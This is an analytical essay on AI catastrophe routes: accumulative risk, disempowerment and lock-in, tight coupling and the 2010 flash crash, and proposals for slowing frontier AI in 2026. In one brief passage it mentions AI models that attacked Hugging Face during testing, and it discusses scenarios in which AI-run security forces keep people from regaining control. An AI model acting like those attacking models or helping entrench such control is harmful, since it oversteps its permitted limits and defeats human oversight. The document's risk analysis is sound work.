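Gradual disempowerment could become permanent without a disaster. But Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A country whose ministries do whatever their AI systems recommend is not permanently disempowered if voters can still elect a government that would change the arrangement and could find people able to run the new one. Even fifty years without recovery would not prove that the loss is permanent, because the society may recover later.

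They express the total probability of these endings as

p(1 − Q) + g,

where p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the probability of avoiding all three endings after one, and g is the probability of reaching an ending without one. If p is 10%, Q is 95% and g is 1%, the total is 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. With these invented numbers, someone who considered only disasters would miss two-thirds of the risk.

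### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as turning the Earth's resources into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. On the "accumulative" route, many moderate harms weaken the systems that absorb shocks, until those systems collapse under a shock they could once have withstood. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. If the accumulative route is real, researchers can't neatly separate existential risks from social harms such as disinformation and job losses.

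Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-made fakes have polluted public debate, criminals have turned household devices into tools for attacking infrastructure, and constant surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The catastrophe then unfolds in steps:

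1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services and crash financial markets that were already unstable.
3. The losses set off protests and riots, and distrust sown by years of disinformation hampers efforts to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that used to be minor grow worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications.
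5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how the harms could worsen one another, but its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. It is therefore unclear how much the accumulated damage contributes to the catastrophe. The scenario also does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

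### How an ordinary shock could be the last

A small calculation shows what accumulated damage can do. Suppose a society's resilience, meaning the largest shock it can absorb, starts at 100, and a shock of 30 arrives every year. Absorbing each shock lowers resilience by 10 points, because it uses up savings, exhausts staff and strains trust. Before the next shock, repairs add back 8% of the year's starting level, since a stronger society can repair more.

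| Shock | Size of shock | Resilience just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 100 |
| 6th | 30 | 88 |
| 11th | 30 | 71 |
| 16th | 30 | 46 |
| 18th | 30 | 32 |
| 19th | 30 | 25 |

The nineteenth shock is no larger than the first, but the society can no longer absorb it. Resilience falls by 2 points in the first year and by more than 7 in the eighteenth, because a weaker society repairs less. If repairs added back 10%, resilience would stay at 100 indefinitely. At 12%, a society at 90 would recover and one at 80 would keep declining, so one unusually bad year could start the decline.

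Nobody has real figures for such a calculation. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to later work and calls for computer simulations. In the early years, a society heading for collapse would look much like a stable one.

### Tight coupling

How far a shock spreads depends on how closely the parts of a system are connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong there at once. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

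Perrow attributed such accidents to the combination of complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways nobody has foreseen. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, because there is little slack, no time to wait and no easy substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failures even if they can't stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare.

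Tight coupling often saves money. A factory that keeps no spare parts has lower costs until a delivery doesn't arrive, so competition can push companies to remove the slack that would have contained a failure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading makes financial markets tightly coupled, and the 2010 flash crash is an unusually well-documented cascade. The CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities, published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

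Investors were already nervous that afternoon. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that it could have sold them as one block or had a person manage the sale.

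High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They rarely hold many contracts for long, so they soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for example, the program's target would double from 1,800 to 3,600, even if no buyer had arrived who would keep the contracts. The falling price made other traders reluctant to buy. By 2.45 pm, buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

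The E-mini was 4.4% below the previous day's close at 2.40 pm and 9.2% below it at its lowest point, between 2.45 and 2.47, according to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010). At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could trigger another sale. Trading resumed with an auction, prices steadied, and by 3.08 pm the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

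The pause broke the loop, although FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program, which had triggered it, kept selling until 2.51 pm, by which time the market was rising. But the pause covered only one product. Buyers had also withdrawn from many individual shares and funds, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Regulators then introduced a similar safeguard for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

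Researchers still disagree about the causes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the sale was for 75,000. These findings suggest that the market failed because it could not absorb the sale, not because the fastest programs malfunctioned. Early reports, such as Drum (2010), repeated the finding that manipulation had not caused the crash. In 2015, however, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market.

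The crash is good evidence that a large sale can bring down a volatile, tightly coupled market within minutes, even if most programs work as designed. It gives little reason to think a whole society could collapse this way, because one exchange could stop all trading in the contract, the companies behind the shares were unharmed, and buyers returned once prices steadied. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades.

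Cascades through essential services may be slower than those a five-second pause can stop, but such a pause can't repair a power station or restore trust in a government. These cascades can also damage the means of repair. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a communications failure that hinders emergency crews, whose delays then prolong the failure.

### What people can undo, and at what cost

Lock-in can develop without anyone choosing it. Suppose a city replaces its ambulance dispatchers with AI. Going back to human dispatchers would cost $8 million in the first year and $4 million more each year after that, as the former staff retire or forget the work. If repeated errors make going back worth $18 million to the city, it will switch back in the third year, when the cost is $16 million, but not in the fourth, when the cost is $20 million, even though it still has the legal right to.

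Changes differ in what it takes to reverse them and in what could rule a reversal out.

| Change | What undoing it takes | What could make it impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A company hands skilled work to AI | New staff, and lost business while they learn | Nobody remains who can do or teach the work |
| A country builds railways to an unusual gauge | Money, and agreement on when to switch | Little, though the cost grows with the network |
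| A developer publishes the files needed to run an AI model | Deleting every copy | Copies that nobody can trace |
| A government stops holding real elections | Mass resistance, or soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Machines that replace those soldiers and officials |

Lock-in is sometimes weaker than it looks. Railways in the southern United States used a wider gauge than most of the country until 1886, when they agreed on a date and moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They had months to prepare, a shared interest in the change and a large workforce. A population that wanted to take back power from a government that had obedient machines might have the shared interest, but it would not have the months to prepare or the large workforce.

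### Would societies recover?

The main reason to doubt accumulative risk is that societies usually repair moderate damage. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation survived. Even serious accidents seldom become catastrophes. In 1984, a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions were missing, such as a crowded, unwarned neighbourhood downwind. Writers on catastrophic risk often assert that damage would be irreversible without showing why.

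Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic only partly supports her argument, because interconnection also helps countries respond to a crisis. The virus spread everywhere within months, but international cooperation helped to produce vaccines in less than a year, and world output regained its earlier level in 2021. Interconnection is more dangerous if every region fails at the same time and none can help the others.

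Shared dependence makes such simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If all four depend on the same AI model, and it fails one time in a hundred, they fail together at least that often, so the catastrophe is at least a hundred times as likely. Past near misses are therefore less reassuring if companies and governments replace many separate safeguards with a few shared systems.

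The best answer to the doubt is that past recoveries depended on people knowing how to do the work, being able to organise, and having enough bargaining power to make rulers listen, all of which AI might weaken. After the Black Death, labour was so scarce that English workers' real wages eventually rose, although Parliament tried to hold wages down. If machines did the work, people who had lost their influence would not have this bargaining power.

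This answer is strongest for permanent disempowerment, because the change that takes away people's influence also takes away their means of regaining it. It is weaker for collapse, because a disaster that destroyed the machines would make human work valuable again. It barely supports predictions of extinction, which still need a specific explanation of how the last survivors would die.

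## What slows or reverses a runaway process

People can act while they can still repair the damage. They strike, vote, sue and change their minds, and governments sometimes agree on limits. A forecast that leaves out such correcting feedback will overestimate how often a reinforcing loop runs away.

### Feedback missing from the gradual scenarios

The scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both describe feedback between the economy, politics and culture. Jedlička criticises them because, in his reading, this feedback only makes matters worse, and the people in the scenarios hardly resist as they watch their society slide towards disaster.

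Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of a runaway process. One is reinterpretation, since people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its measurable effects. A rumour can ruin a sound bank, and a widespread belief that AI threatens everyone's job could produce strict laws before many jobs are lost. People who lose work or independence may also organise. He mentions strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to spoil AI training data, and expects skilled professionals to organise better than earlier displaced workers could.

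Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control of its companies. AI will therefore probably spread at different speeds, which makes people less likely to lose influence everywhere at once. Finally, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. For example, someone may rebel against an AI carer that gives too many orders.

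Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI changes how societies develop or govern it. A prediction of catastrophe could then turn out to be false because it led people to prevent the catastrophe.

This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong these forces are, and some can work in the other direction. People attached to AI companions may resist limits on them, and workers whose income depends on AI may form what he calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc. A government that crushes a revolt may also become harder to change, so conflict doesn't necessarily lead to correction. By his account, Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution but expect automated security forces to contain it. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they can still succeed.

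### The Luddites and the screenwriters

The Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. In Nottinghamshire they mostly attacked employers who paid less than the customary rates, and some employers raised pay for a while. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The machines spread anyway, and within a generation the Yorkshire croppers, who finished cloth by hand, had lost their trade.

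Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots of 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places near the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before Parliament widened the vote.

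In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract stopped studios from treating AI output as source material, a practice that could have reduced writers' credit and pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. The contract did not ban training AI on writers' scripts or guarantee them work. Their union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, but the strike had shortened that season and studios were also ordering fewer series.

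The writers could strike legally, whereas British law banned trade unions until 1824. They also had bargaining power because studios could not yet make good programmes without them. Their success supports Jedlička's expectation of effective resistance, but it depended on studios needing writers, and AI might remove that need. The contract restricted how one industry used AI but did not slow the development of more capable models.

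Elections give people influence even if no employer needs their work. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American voters expressed unhappiness about AI in the November midterm elections. The Democrats, whose leaders have called for legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Federal legislation had largely stalled, and President Trump may still oppose a new law, so the elections have not yet changed what developers must do.

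### Slow adoption

Even without resistance, new technologies usually take a long time to change an economy. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each step takes time, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They favour making society more resilient over restricting who can develop AI.

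The economic evidence since then mostly supports them. Software releases have risen much less than coding activity, and AI has caused no visible mass unemployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish training it. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development within months. The models that attacked Hugging Face did harm during testing, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have contained those models, and that Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Slow adoption therefore does much to delay the replacement of workers but little to slow AI research that speeds up AI research.

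### Three precedents between states

Countries have sometimes slowed or stopped a dangerous activity that each had a reason to continue.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The companies could develop substitutes, and richer countries later helped poorer ones pay for the change. Members of the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions turned the problem into something closer to an assurance game, because once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. When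 scientists detected unexpected emissions of one CFC in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

Limits on American and Soviet missiles had mixed results. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which each could count from satellites. They did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so the competition continued as both added warheads. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country inspected the other's sites, and the two destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

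The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted inspection rules, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would fail to detect cheating and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

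The table compares four conditions that seem to have helped, and adds AI.

| Condition | CFCs | Missiles | Biological weapons | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A few large producers | Two superpowers | Many capable states | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Verifiable conduct | Emissions show up in the air | Satellites can count launchers | A weapons laboratory can look like a medical one | Data centres are visible, but their work isn't |
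| Cheap substitutes | New chemicals | Not needed, as each side kept enough missiles to deter attack | Other weapons | Less capable AI, for some uses |
| Shared fear | Skin cancer | Nuclear war | Disease that could spread back | Uneven |

The three cases suggest that a shared fear is not enough if nobody can check what the others are doing, and that rivals will move their competition to whatever an agreement leaves out. Three cases can't show that all four conditions are necessary.

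AI has few leading developers, but limits on it may become harder to verify. Suppose an agreement limits training runs that need 90,000 chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same training would need only 10,000 chips two years later, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller data centres. A company or army that wants the most capable system will also not accept a weaker one as a substitute.

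### The brakes people have proposed for AI

By December 2026 there were several proposals and agreements for slowing or controlling AI, each acting on a different loop.

| Measure | Loop it acts on | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI research that speeds up AI research | Nothing | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same loop, and the race between companies | Nothing until Congress passes it | Regulators, and evaluators inside the companies |
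| White House accord | The race between companies | Voluntary controls and audits | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards |
| US–China dialogue | The race between states | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody |
| State safety and audit laws | The race between companies | Safety plans, incident reports or audits, depending on the state | State authorities and auditors |
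| Token tax | Governments' declining need for citizens | Nothing until a government adopts it | Cloud companies and tax authorities |

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, who signed it, said it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That knowledge could be enough to change what developers do if each would slow down provided the others did (an assurance game), but not if each would gain by continuing whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma).

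Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that investors put pressure on the companies not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown.

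Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into principles for a federal law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, give evaluators "employee-like access", and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has begun trialling a 14-day version of this wait, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

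The wait directly slows the research loop. Suppose each new model is twice as capable as the last, takes four months to develop, and can't be developed without its predecessor's help. Capability then grows eightfold a year. A 14-day wait lengthens each round to about four and a half months and reduces growth to about 6.3-fold, while a 90-day wait reduces it to about 3.3-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. But the same wait slows a faster loop proportionally more. If AI could complete each round in a month, a 90-day wait would lengthen the round to four months.

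Evaluators inside a company could check which model its engineers were using. They would still need a rule for what counts as a new model. Without one, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates. They would also need to know whether an AI system that fixed a bug in the company's software was "developing" the next model.

Amodei encourages Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in it. This is correcting feedback through the job market. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's wider strategy of leading by example. He argues that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages others to compete, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

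Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by 31 January as well.

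These dates are voluntary commitments, so a company that misses them breaks no law. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their internal controls. Until such standards exist, two auditors could examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could hire the more lenient one. The accord could make dangerous failures less likely, but it doesn't limit the speed of development. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

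The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November. An incident channel can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't reduce what either side expects to gain by being ahead.

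When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, the two leaders agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, so neither side can point to an agreed text if the other breaks it. Trump also called AI "almost completely good" and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

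Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who disclose dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is less than the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines. A company could also publish a good plan and not follow it. Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 address this weakness with independent auditors, but an audit is only as strict as the standard the auditor applies. Congress could also override state rules, though Amodei opposes a broad override, according to Mowshowitz.

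Token taxes act on a different loop, in which governments lose their reasons to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. A token is a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge at the point of sale, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without large data centres would also receive revenue.

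AI companies could under-report their sales, so the proposal relies on the cloud companies that run their models. A cloud company would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort an auditor would inspect the system from inside. People who run a model on their own computers would be harder to tax, a problem Irwin and colleagues leave to future research.

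A larger gap in the proposal is that it would tax only final consumers. To avoid discouraging investment, it would exempt AI services that one business sells to another. An employer who replaced a clerk with such a service would pay no token tax, so the tax would not remove the financial advantage of replacing people. The tax would raise money to support them, but a government that relied on taxes from AI could come to resemble an oil state. It would depend on its citizens for this revenue only if they still had enough money to be important customers.

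None of these measures had become a binding national limit on the pace of AI by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a much stronger measure, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei, however, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

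### Who benefits from a slowdown

A slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of annual income for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

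Lawmakers can reduce this effect by limiting the rules to the largest developers. California reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. Safety advocates warn that exempting smaller models is risky because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Private agreements between leading developers raise more suspicion than public rules. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September, claiming that the main developers had broken competition law by agreeing to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from that law a ruse and proposes its own structure for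 safety talks. A law that set the pace for everyone would make a private deal unnecessary. It would also make the terms public, which is a good reason to prefer it even if the companies are sincere.

### The power to stop a race

A regulator that can block any company's model could abuse that power. It might delay a company that had criticised the president and approve a less safe model from a friend of the government. An international body with similar authority would be even harder for voters to remove. Alexander's "Gardener", a single ruler who ends destructive competition, is the extreme case of such concentrated power.

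The treaties suggest that separating checking from commanding is a partial solution. American and Soviet inspectors could count the other side's missiles but not command its army. The Montreal Protocol pressured countries outside the treaty by restricting trade with them, without a world police force. A national AI law could similarly leave tests to independent evaluators, publish the thresholds in advance, let companies appeal to a court, and expire unless the legislature renewed it. These protections slow decisions, which is dangerous if a model is already causing harm, so a regulator may need the power to order a short emergency stop before a court reviews the order.

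The danger of concentrated power remains even without such a body. A company or state that wins the race and keeps its lead may have more power than any regulator, with fewer people able to overrule it.

### The costs of delay

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay could lead to three million more deaths. Supporters of a slowdown reply that a catastrophe could kill far more people. With 8.2 billion people alive, a delay that led to three million deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A delay might not achieve even this small reduction. If a company used the extra six months only to improve its products, the delay would postpone AI's benefits without making anyone safer.

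Countries also fear losing their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed new models by six months to test them, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

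The estimate depends on how much Chinese companies still need to copy, which may decrease as they improve. It also shows that different kinds of delay have different effects. Holding back a release gives testers more time but doesn't slow the research loop, because the developer can keep using the model internally.
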